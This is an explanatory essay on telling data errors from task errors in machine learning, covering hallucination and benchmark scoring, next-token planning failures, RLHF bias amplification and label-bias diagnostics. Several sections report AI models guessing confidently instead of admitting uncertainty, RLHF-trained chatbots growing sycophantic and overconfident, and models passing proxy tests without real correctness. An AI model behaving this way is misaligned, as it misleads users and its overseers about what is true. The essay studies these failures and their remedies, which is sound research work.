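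A model can also avoid these errors without any new text by saying "I don't know". A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. The paper uses this example to argue against the view that hallucinations are inevitable. The bound still applies when the training text contains such answers, because imitating them does not teach a model when to give them. A model should say "I don't know" when asked about something it has failed to learn, and the people who wrote the text could not have known what that would be.

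Other errors come from the model's design, and no amount of text can remove them. Trigram models, an older kind of language model, predicted each word from the previous two. After "She was completely out of" or "He was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both cases, and likewise "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it will choose the wrong pronoun at least half the time.

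Counting letters is a current example of the problem. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. The model receives the word as four tokens rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells out the word first and counts correctly. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training text. If so, the difference comes from how the company trained R1 to approach problems.

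### Giving credit for "I don't know"

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly on human ratings, to make them useful, and use standard tests to compare the results. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine gave one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The tenth gave some credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained a falsehood.

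Under the usual scoring, a model can never lose points by guessing. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. The guesser scores 64 and the other model 60, although the guesser made 36 false statements. This is a fault in the task, and a developer who selects or trains models by such scores will tend to get models that guess.

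The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability c of being right, the expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if c is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) At 80 percent confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer, while at 60 percent it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should not. In the two-model example, the careful model still scores 60, but the guesser now scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

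Some school examinations have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold. Otherwise, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does may each suit some purpose, and no single model can be best. They also want the rule included in the main tests that developers already compete on. A separate test for hallucination would have little influence if all the others continued to reward guessing.

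The case for the rule has so far been about incentives, but the rule also requires a model's confidence to bear some relation to its accuracy. The paper reprints plots from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence in multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and notes that models can lose this match in later training. If so, pretraining already gives a model much of the information it needs to abstain, and the later stages fail to use it. The rule would help less with errors like those about the scientists if a strong association makes a model confident in its wrong answer.

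Web search supplies missing facts and reduces hallucinations, but it doesn't change how answers are graded. When a search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores at least as well as "I don't know".

### Correct next words and a failure to plan

Next-word prediction can also fail on a task with complete, correct answers and no missing facts. A common criticism is that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1 percent chance of a wrong token at each step, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87 percent. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, regard this as the less serious problem, because a program that checks each step and goes back after a mistake might repair it. They looked for tasks where training does not produce an accurate predictor.

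The task is to find a route on a simple map. Several separate paths lead out from a central starting point, and one of them ends at the goal. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links, the starting point and the goal, and must write out the route. For example, if the paths are S–K–M–P and S–R–T–W and the goal is W, the correct answer is S, R, T, W. The route is easy to find by reading backwards from W, because only one link leads into each of W, T and R.

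In ordinary training, the model receives the correct earlier words whenever it predicts the next one, a procedure called teacher-forcing. When it predicts T, it already has R, and only one link in the list starts at R. It can look up T without considering the goal, then look up W in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

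Only the first step, from S to R, requires looking ahead. Once the model has learned to look up the later steps, it can no longer learn anything about planning from them, and the first step alone is too hard to learn from. When the model has to write a route by itself, it can do no better than pick a path at random, so on a map with five paths it would be right one time in five.

Both a transformer and Mamba, a network with a different design, failed in this way on new maps of the same kind they had trained on. So unlike the failure with cows and camels, this one does not come from a difference between training and test data. More maps in the same format would allow the same cheat. When the researchers changed the objective so that the model had to predict several words of the route at once, without seeing the correct earlier ones, it succeeded in some settings.

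The best possible next-word predictor would solve the task, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. A model that always takes the right first step has the lowest loss, but training does not produce one. Chou and Hoang's small transformers failed similarly on balanced data.

Rewriting the same training routes to run from the goal back to the start should remove the difficulty, because every step would have only one link to follow. But this would change the labels, and somebody has to understand the cheat before making that change. The result also doesn't show that current language models cannot plan. The maps are artificial, and a model that writes out its reasoning can trace the route backwards before it answers. Reinforcement learning also doesn't supply the cues that make the cheat possible, because the model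 produces its own earlier words.

### Falsehoods copied from text

Selecting better text helps most clearly when the text itself is wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 sentences on a subject repeat a myth and 40 state the truth. A model that matches the text will repeat the myth 60 percent of the time. Removing 50 of the false sentences lowers that to 20 percent, with the same objective and half as much text.

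Kalai and colleagues list errors copied from training data among the causes of hallucination, but do not analyse them formally because they consider the mechanism obvious. They cite Lin and colleagues on models imitating human misconceptions, Levy and colleagues on conspiracy theories, and Alber and colleagues on medical models, which attackers can corrupt by planting falsehoods in the training data. They also cite evidence that later training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so selecting better text is not the only remedy.

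A developer needs something to serve as gold labels, such as experts' judgements or reference works, to tell which sentences are false. Checking a widespread myth takes relatively little work per sentence, since one decision covers thousands of sentences. A false date in a single obituary takes as much work to check but affects only one answer.

Strict selection can also reduce coverage, because a filter that discards every document containing an error discards the correct facts in those documents too. A birthday that appeared in two documents may now appear in only one, and a birthday that appeared in one may disappear. A model trained on the filtered text might then invent more birthdays, even though it would repeat fewer myths.

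## Can more human ratings correct the biases of human ratings?

After pretraining, developers train chatbots on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The ratings are usually choices between two answers to the same question. The label is the rater's choice, while the target is which answer is more accurate or useful. The two often match, but raters may also choose an answer because it is longer or flatters them.

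### From choices to scores

Most of the reward models that learn from these choices rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

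Suppose that raters who see two equally accurate and useful answers choose the longer one 60 percent of the time. The score gap that fits these choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points in favour of the longer answer. The extra length doesn't help users but, as with the clinic's bills, more ratings would only make the estimate of this gap more precise. A preference that most raters share doesn't cancel out, as it would if half the raters liked long answers and the other half liked short ones just as much.

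### How training enlarges a small preference

The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers with higher scores, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this problem. An ideally trained chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(original probability of the answer) × e^(β × score)

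where β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

If a chatbot originally gives long and short answers equally often, a gap of 0.41 points multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.5 to the power of β. If β is 1, the chatbot gives long answers 60 percent of the time, the same rate at which raters choose them. If β is 10, the odds become 58 to 1 and the chatbot gives long answers 98 percent of the time. Training has then greatly exaggerated the raters' mild preference, even though the reward model predicts their choices correctly.

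Developers can get a similar result without retraining the chatbot by having it write several answers and showing only the highest-scoring one. If each answer is equally likely to be short or long, and long answers score even slightly higher but are otherwise the same, the best of eight will be short only when all eight are short, which happens one time in 256. In practice, differences in quality also influence which answer wins.

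Shapira and colleagues apply the analysis to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. They assume a reward model trained on unlimited ratings, so their results do not depend on a shortage of data. When β is small, training makes the chatbot more sycophantic if answers that agree with the false belief have a higher average score than answers that correct it. The change is small if the original chatbot almost always corrects the belief, because there are few agreeing answers for training to reinforce.

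Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without causing this problem. Suppose raters compare an agreeing answer equally often with each of ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 1 percent of the time against the tenth. They then choose agreement in 54 percent of all comparisons, yet the average score gap slightly favours the corrections because the large gap with the tenth outweighs the small gaps with the other nine.

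### Biases that the reward model exaggerates

A reward model can also favour a feature more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one of these features, for instance by padding it with redundant phrases, and then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The two rewrites therefore differed mainly in that feature. Three people compared each pair, and the researchers took the majority's choice.

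Four reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4 percent of comparisons on average, while random guessing would disagree in about half. They disagreed most over jargon and vagueness, and least over lists, which people liked too. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between each feature and the choices was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, meaning that people slightly avoided these features while the reward model clearly favoured them.

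The ratings used in training offer a possible explanation. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the original raters chose the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. People were less favourable to jargon in the controlled pairs, where little else differed. In ordinary answers, jargon may often accompany real expertise, and a reward model that cannot separate the two will partly reward the jargon itself. This would be a spurious correlation, like the one between cows and grass.

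The researchers addressed this by adding data in which the correlation fails. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used a language model to add it to the rejected answer. Further training on these counterfactual examples, mixed with ordinary comparisons, reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Disagreement fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

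Disagreement with people rose by about 5 points for lists and 4 points for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured these features more than people did, so the new examples made them favour the features less than people did. People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, so a reward model that favours it less often counts as worse on this measure, even if its users would be better off.

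A larger amount of ordinary data can also reduce a bias that a model has exaggerated. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, with users' votes as labels. Early in training, a model picked the answer with more votes 82 percent of the time when that answer was the longer one, but only 57 percent of the time when it was shorter. As the model saw more pairs, the first figure stayed roughly level and the second rose. The models' choices still depended on length more than the votes did, but the difference tended to shrink with more data and larger models.

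More votes also helped the models to detect answers with deliberate flaws, and helped the largest model to recognise correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. But more votes did not steadily improve the models' agreement with the overall preferences of Arena users, trained raters or the language model GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models became less influenced by style and so disagreed more with judges who like long answers. Allowing for style did not fully explain the lack of progress, and they leave the question open.

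### Biases that the raters hold

Counterfactual examples can make a reward model's scores better match its raters' judgments, but the raters may be biased themselves. Shapira and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger number made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment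 does not separate the raters' own bias from any exaggeration of it by the reward models.

The same researchers propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief, just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. To do this, a developer must detect agreement and know which beliefs are false, and the ratings don't provide either. The researchers also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question rates the answers, since people with a misconception may like an answer that shares it. If so, independent raters would provide better data, at least for misconceptions that few people hold.

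Working conditions might also create a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a share f of the ratings comes from people in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing such an answer by δ, then

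recorded probability = probability without stress + f × δ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.53, a score gap of about 0.12 points. With β = 10, training would multiply the odds of the supportive answer by about 3.3.

Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not change f × δ. If colleagues also react alike, their ratings contain less information than the same number of independent ratings. In one of the paper's examples, raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1. A thousand of these raters would give an estimate about as precise as one from 48 independent raters.

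All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure stress, or any change in preferences, among people who rate chatbot answers. The evidence they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where researchers and journalists have documented distressing material, heavy workloads and little support. Their planned pilot study would test whether they can reliably measure emotional style in chatbot answers, but not whether raters' stress caused it. The arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share. So does Burns and colleagues' finding that student models average out random errors but keep systematic ones. It is not known whether stress produces such a bias in RLHF.

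### Curating millions of comparisons

The strongest evidence that better data helps comes from a project that checked existing comparisons. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million of them. In the first stage, people verified a set of labels using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled further comparisons, guided by similar examples that people had verified. The team repeatedly looked for comparisons like those that its current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, reward models and language models checked the remaining millions of comparisons without human help.

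The table compares one of the resulting reward models with an earlier one from the same company and with the best earlier open model in the comparison. Scores are in percent. The last column covers cases where the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

| Reward model | Average of seven tests | Human preferences | Correct answers | Misleading style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 69.1 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 49.3 |
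| Best earlier open model, 70 billion parameters | 73.8 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 85.8 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 86.5 |

These gains depended on checking the comparisons. In experiments with an earlier version of the data, a reward model trained on 12 million additional unchecked comparisons did no better than one trained on the small starting set. Adding checked comparisons kept improving performance, and about 290,000 of them were enough to beat the best earlier model.

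These scores come from benchmarks in which a reward model judges existing answers. Where human choices serve as the answer key, as in the column for human preferences, a bias that all the raters share counts as correct. Liu and colleagues found that models that scored higher on RewardBench, a popular test, did not consistently score higher on other tests. They report strong results from using their reward models, but a later experiment with one of these models exposed a problem that benchmark scores can fail to show.

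### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used the 8-billion-parameter model from the table to train a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To discourage long answers, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Its confidence also became less useful for telling which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

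Training without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which a correction makes one feature less rewarding and training increases another that the reward model also scores highly. Leaving out expressions of doubt shortens an answer and makes it sound more confident, which reward models tend to score higher. Some of the lost accuracy may have a different cause, such as shorter answers leaving less room for reasoning. The experiment covers only one chatbot, with four training runs at each setting.

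The paper also proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere, even if the test includes a perfect measure of quality. In the proof, only the chatbot's original behaviour varies, while the reward model, the correction and the test answers stay the same. The test scores are therefore identical, but training improves one chatbot and gives another a new bias.

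One published method for removing length bias reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers in a test set. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same question, they found that the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. Chatbot training depends on comparisons within a question, so the researchers recommend examining the answers a chatbot gives after training, including features that nobody tried to correct. None of the 30 studies of bias correction they surveyed reported enough to rule out that the correction had replaced one bias with another.

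New ratings of the trained chatbot's answers could reveal its overconfidence, but only if the raters noticed which confident answers were wrong.

### Checking answers instead of comparing impressions

For some questions, developers can replace human ratings with verifiers like those used to train reasoning models. These can check answers to mathematics problems with known solutions and computer code that comes with tests. A longer or more flattering answer then gets no extra reward. Shapira and colleagues point out that a bias in such a reward means the check is faulty, whereas a reward learned from ratings can be biased because it accurately reflects what people chose. A check can still be a proxy, since code may pass every test and fail on an untested input.

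People can also check answers instead of just stating a preference. Liu and colleagues compared three annotation procedures, starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0. Annotators raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also received a task description and judging guidelines, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure, which included searching for facts and having code run. The same people worked on similar comparisons each time, so most of the improvement came from the information and tools they used. This is better data, but it also changes the label from the answer that looks better to the answer that holds up when checked.

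Such checks take time, so a developer may combine a small verified set with many ordinary ratings, using the methods described earlier for gold labels.

Liu and colleagues note that simple rules cannot capture many of the things people want from an answer. For a birthday poem, what the reader likes is close to the target, so more ratings from similar readers are useful. An answer about medication needs labels from both a pharmacist, who can check whether the dose is right, and the patient, who is a better judge of whether the explanation is clear.

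## How to tell a data error from a task error

It helps a developer to know why a model fails before paying for more ratings, cleaner records or a different label. The usual checks compare the model's predictions with the labels of new cases. These checks measure how well the model predicts the label, but they can't show that the label is the wrong thing to predict, because they treat it as the correct answer.

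### What the labels can show

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer one of the most informative of these checks. They ask why a model makes more errors for one group than for another, and split each group's average error into

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible predictions from the available features. Bias here means a fault of the model rather than of the labels, such as the extra error from fitting a straight line to a curve. Variance is the extra error that arises because another sample of training cases would have produced a different model. For yes-or-no predictions, the noise and variance terms carry weights, since a chance change in a prediction can also correct a mistake. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

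gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

Each term suggests a different remedy. A difference in noise means that the features are more informative about one group than the other, so the developer should collect additional features. Chen and colleagues prove that, without new information, a model can close this gap only by making some predictions worse than they need to be. A more flexible model can reduce a difference in bias, and more examples, especially from the group with less data, can reduce a difference in variance.

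To find out what more examples are worth, a developer can train the model on larger and larger samples and plot its error, which gives a learning curve. Chen and colleagues fit the formula

error with n examples = α × n^(−β) + δ

where δ is the error that would remain with unlimited examples. If α is 2, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.10, the error is 30 percent with 100 examples, 12 percent with 10,000 and 10.2 percent with a million. Beyond 10,000, more examples would achieve little.

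Chen and colleagues applied this to US census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model wrongly predicted a low income for 38.8 percent of high-earning men and 44.8 percent of high-earning women. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between these error rates shrank by 40 percent. The fitted curves suggested that the gap would level off at about 4 percentage points, so more examples would narrow it but not close it. Among managers and executives, the model made this error for 41.2 percent of high-earning women but only 15.7 percent of high-earning men. They suggest that the features may explain male managers' salaries better than female managers', in which case finer job categories might help.

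Their other cases led to different remedies. For book reviews, the model's errors were larger for books by women, which made up only 18 percent of the reviews. The curves showed almost no difference in noise, and adding reviews of books by women sharply reduced the errors. For cancer patients in intensive care, error rates in predicting death ranged from 12 to 30 percent across ethnic groups. More patient notes seemed unlikely to help, so Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

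Estimates of δ are uncertain because the other term dominates the curve at realistic sample sizes. The larger problem is that every quantity in the formula is measured against the label. Chen and colleagues mention that income predictions may help determine a person's market worth. If employers underpay women, the census still records their incomes correctly. Noise, bias and variance could then be equal for both sexes even though the model undervalued women. Chen and colleagues say they do not address historical bias in labels.

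The invented clinic has the same problem. The clerks' mistakes are equally large for both groups of patients, so with enough bills the breakdown by group would show no gap. A second learning curve, measuring the model's error against need, would expose the fault. Going from four to 100 bills of each kind greatly reduces the model's error in predicting the average bill, but its typical error against need falls only from about 1,090 dollars to 1,062. When the first curve falls and the second barely falls, the model is getting better at predicting the wrong thing. But drawing the second curve requires information about need that the bills do not contain.

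### Checks that use outside evidence

The cheapest way to get such information is to relabel a random sample of cases. People who haven't seen the original labels record the same quantity again, with more care. If 20 of 200 original labels are wrong, the error rate is about 10 percent, give or take two percentage points. The developer can also see whether errors are equally common in all groups. Checking only the cases where the model and the label disagree finds more errors per hour, but it misses errors that the model has learned to reproduce. Relabelling doesn't change how the label is defined, so if the labels prove accurate and the model still fails its users, the most likely cause is the task.

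To test the definition itself with gold labels, the developer picks patients with the same score from each group and records how ill they are. In the clinic, patients with a predicted cost of 3,500 dollars have an average of 3.5 illnesses in the first group and five in the second. If the number of illnesses among these patients has a standard deviation of 1.5 in each group, examining 50 patients per group is enough to estimate the difference of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.3. A sample far too small to train a model can therefore be large enough to show that the label is biased. The check fails if the gold labels have the same bias, or if the patients who agree to be examined differ from those who refuse.

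When gold labels are unavailable, the developer can train a second model on a different label, keeping the cases, features and method the same, and compare the people each model selects. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with the health algorithm. If the selections differ, the choice of label matters, but the comparison does not show which label is closer to the target. If the selections agree, both labels may still share a bias.

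Choosing between the labels takes judgement, because the data do not contain the target, and high accuracy can distort that judgement. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026), 48 people chose labels using a tool that quickly trained and tested a model for each candidate. They tended towards labels that were easy to predict but poorly suited to the goal, whether the tool recommended labels by accuracy or made no recommendations. Showing an estimate of each label's relevance reduced this tendency.

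An easier label is still sometimes the better choice. Guo and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors would like a warning 12 hours ahead, but a reliable warning three or six hours ahead may be more useful than an unreliable earlier one.

### Looking for shortcuts

Shortcuts need a different check, because the labels may be perfect. The developer tests the model on exceptions to the usual pattern, such as cows on sand, and checks whether accuracy falls. But someone first has to suspect that the model relies on the background, and accuracy may fall because unusual pictures are harder for other reasons. In medical images, people often cannot see the feature that a network uses.

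Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a method called OSCAR for such cases. Suppose a hospital suspects that a network for detecting fluid around the lungs relies on the patient's sex. The method has four steps:

1. Besides the suspect network, train a reference network for the same task on balanced data, and a third network to predict sex.
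2. For every test image, compute a map of how much each part of the image influenced each network's output.
3. Divide the images into regions, rank the regions by influence, and combine the rankings into one for each network.
4. Measure how far the suspect network's ranking resembles that of the sex network, after removing whatever the reference network's ranking explains.

The last step gives a partial correlation between −1 and 1. A high value suggests that the suspect network relies on the same parts of the input as the sex network, beyond the overlap that the task explains.

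Achara and colleagues tried this on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, after making sex or gender a strong shortcut in the training data. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. For faces and X-rays, only 50 of the 10,000 training images were exceptions to the shortcut. As they raised the share of exceptions to 40 percent, accuracy in the worst group improved and the correlations fell, below zero for faces and towards zero for X-rays. For faces, the method also located the shortcut. The network was meant to recognise blond hair, but the suspicious regions included the lower part of the face.

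Using a simple classifier to read the attribute from a network's internal features, as Müller and Berens did, was much less informative here. For one type of network trained on faces, such a classifier distinguished men from women with 98 percent accuracy when the network had learned the shortcut and 97 percent when it had been trained on balanced data. A network can evidently contain information about gender without relying on it.

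OSCAR requires a record of the suspected attribute, roughly aligned images and trustworthy influence maps. It works on whole datasets, so it can miss a shortcut that affects only some patients. The reference network may also rely on shortcuts, and similar rankings don't prove that one network uses the other's cues. The method also doesn't test whether the label is the right thing to predict.

### Testing for an outcome that the model should not predict

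Sometimes a developer can name the wrong thing that a model might be predicting. For example, an admissions model might predict the applicant's gender when it should predict success in the course. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, the statistician Amanda Coston presents a formal test of whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than an impermissible one. This property, discriminant validity, is one of the kinds of construct validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe.

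The test requires at least one acceptable proxy for the target, but not a record of the target itself. The analyst first uses a separate set of cases to convert the model's scores into probabilities for each outcome. This step, called calibration, matters because some outcomes may be more common than others. The analyst then calculates the loss for each outcome in each remaining case. Suppose a student is a woman with good grades, and the calibrated probabilities are 70 percent for good grades and 55 percent for being a woman. The losses are −log(0.70) = 0.36 and −log(0.55) = 0.60, so the model predicts this student's grades better than her gender.

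When each case has several acceptable outcomes, the analyst ranks the losses within each case from smallest to largest and averages the impermissible outcome's rank across cases. With three acceptable outcomes and one impermissible one, the average would be 2.5 if the four were interchangeable. To test whether a higher average could be due to chance, a program repeatedly shuffles the losses within each case and recalculates the average. The model passes if at most 5 percent of the shuffles produce an average at least as high as the original.

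Coston applied the test to a model that predicted first-year law school grades from students' admission test scores and college grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7 percent of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4 percent. The test did not establish validity for race, recorded as white or non-white, because race was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent of students. A second model, trained to hide race from a rival classifier, did not pass for race either, though both models would have passed without calibration.

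The result for race needs care, because calibration does not fully remove the effect of how common an outcome is. In these data, 93 percent of students were white. Giving every student a 93 percent chance of being white produces an average loss of about 0.25, while giving every student an even chance of above-median grades produces 0.69. Scores with no information about race could therefore seem to predict race better than they predict grades. A measure that does not depend on how common each outcome is gives better evidence. The first model scored a white student above a non-white student 89 percent of the time, but it scored a student with above-median first-year grades above one without them only 63 percent of the time. The concern about race is therefore well founded for that model. The second model's scores correlated only weakly with race, so its failure may be due more to the uneven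 proportions.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a model is flawed. The procedure limits how often a flawed model passes but not how often a sound one fails, and a sound model can easily fail when the sample is small. Suppose 80 of 100 models are sound and 20 are flawed, and that half the sound models and one of the flawed ones pass. Of the 59 models that fail, 40 are sound. Developers should therefore respond to a failure by first collecting more evaluation data. If the model keeps failing, Coston recommends re-examining the task and perhaps training on another label. Developers who try several models must also apply a stricter threshold, since each additional model increases the chance that a flawed one passes by luck.

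Passing the test is also limited evidence. Coston tested COMPAS, the commercial risk score for defendants, with re-arrest within two years as the acceptable outcome. The test did not establish that the score predicted re-arrest better than it predicted whether the defendant was under 25. The comparison with race narrowly failed, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Even if COMPAS had passed, it might still have been a poor guide to offending, because re-arrest is a doubtful proxy for it. The test also can rule out only the impermissible outcomes that the tester specifies.

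### Changing one thing at a time

An experiment can measure how much of a failure comes from the data and how much from the task. The developer holds the data fixed and changes the label or the training objective, then holds the task fixed and changes the data. The developer gives all the resulting models the same test against gold labels. The table shows invented results for the clinic, as the percentage of the sickest patients that each model finds.

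| | Trained to predict bills | Trained to predict illness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing patients | 40 | 60 |
| Existing and newly recruited patients | 42 | 70 |

A developer who recruited patients but kept the old label would gain 2 points and might conclude that data hardly matter. With the better label, the same patients add 10 points. Of the total gain of 30 points, 2 come from the patients alone, 20 from the label alone, and 8 only from changing both. The share of the failure due to data therefore has no single value, but the table still shows that changing the label should come first.

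Several studies described earlier ran half of this experiment by keeping the data and changing what the model was trained to predict. A new label for the same patients greatly reduced the health algorithm's bias, and a new objective for the same maps let some models plan a route. Fang and colleagues varied both the data and the objective, and found that the training images, rather than the contrastive objective, made CLIP robust.

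Few people can afford to train the largest models even twice. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) examines cheaper substitutes, such as running the experiment on small models. This sometimes works well, and one team accurately predicted a 67-billion-parameter model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But several studies found that such predictions hold only while the mix of training text stays the same, which is a serious weakness if the experiment changes the mix. Small models also can't be used to study abilities that appear only in large ones.

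Another substitute is to change the large model after pretraining instead of repeating the pretraining, but this can measure a different effect. In privacy research, for example, fine-tuning often repeats the same text many times, whereas in pretraining the text may appear only once and the model may forget it. The fine-tuned model therefore leaks more of that text than the original would. Researchers also save money by scoring models on a small part of a benchmark, but these estimates have failed for the best models.

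Comparing released models takes the fewest resources, but it cannot separate the effects of causes that changed together. Newer models reach the same scores with less computing power, which might be due to better designs, but König and colleagues point out that developers also tuned their training data more closely to the benchmarks over the same years. The comparison between GPT-4 and o1 has the same weakness.

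### From observation to next step

The table lists common observations, their most likely explanations and what to try next. The first three rows apply only if the label is right, so a developer who doubts the label should start at the fourth.

| Observation | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Error against the labels is still falling as examples are added | Too few examples | Collect more, especially from small groups |
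| Error has levelled off, but a more flexible model lowers it | Model too simple | Change the model |
| Error has levelled off for every model | Missing features or random label noise | Relabel a sample, then look for new features |
| Careful relabelling changes many labels | Faulty records | Clean the labels and check whether errors differ by group |
| Labels survive relabelling but differ systematically from gold labels | Proxy label | Change the label or correct it with gold labels |
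| Past decisions affected the recorded outcomes | Label describes the old policy | Run an experiment or use causal methods |
| Model fails mainly on exceptions to a familiar pattern | Shortcut | Add exceptions, rebalance the data or change the objective |
| Model predicts each step correctly but fails when it works alone | Training objective | Change the objective with the data held fixed |
| Informed users disagree about the right answer | Contested target | Decide what the model is for |

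A model can match several rows. The clinic's records contain both clerks' mistakes and a biased proxy, and a developer who finds the mistakes in an audit may stop looking before finding the proxy.

### Faulty questions and doubtful benchmarks

An AI system's benchmark score is a proxy for an ability. It can be misleading because some items are faulty, which is a data error, or because the items measure something other than that ability, which is a task error.

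Relabelling finds the faulty items. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Auditing the failures is an efficient way to find such tests, but the rate among the other problems may be much lower, and this method would miss most tests that accept wrong solutions.

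Better tests and corrected answers can repair these faults. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Correcting the answers can't undo that exposure, so fixing it requires new problems.

Even a benchmark with perfect answers may not measure the ability in its title. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2 percent defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8 percent of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4 percent of the benchmarks came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to, and only 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The figures are approximate because reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately. The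 review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

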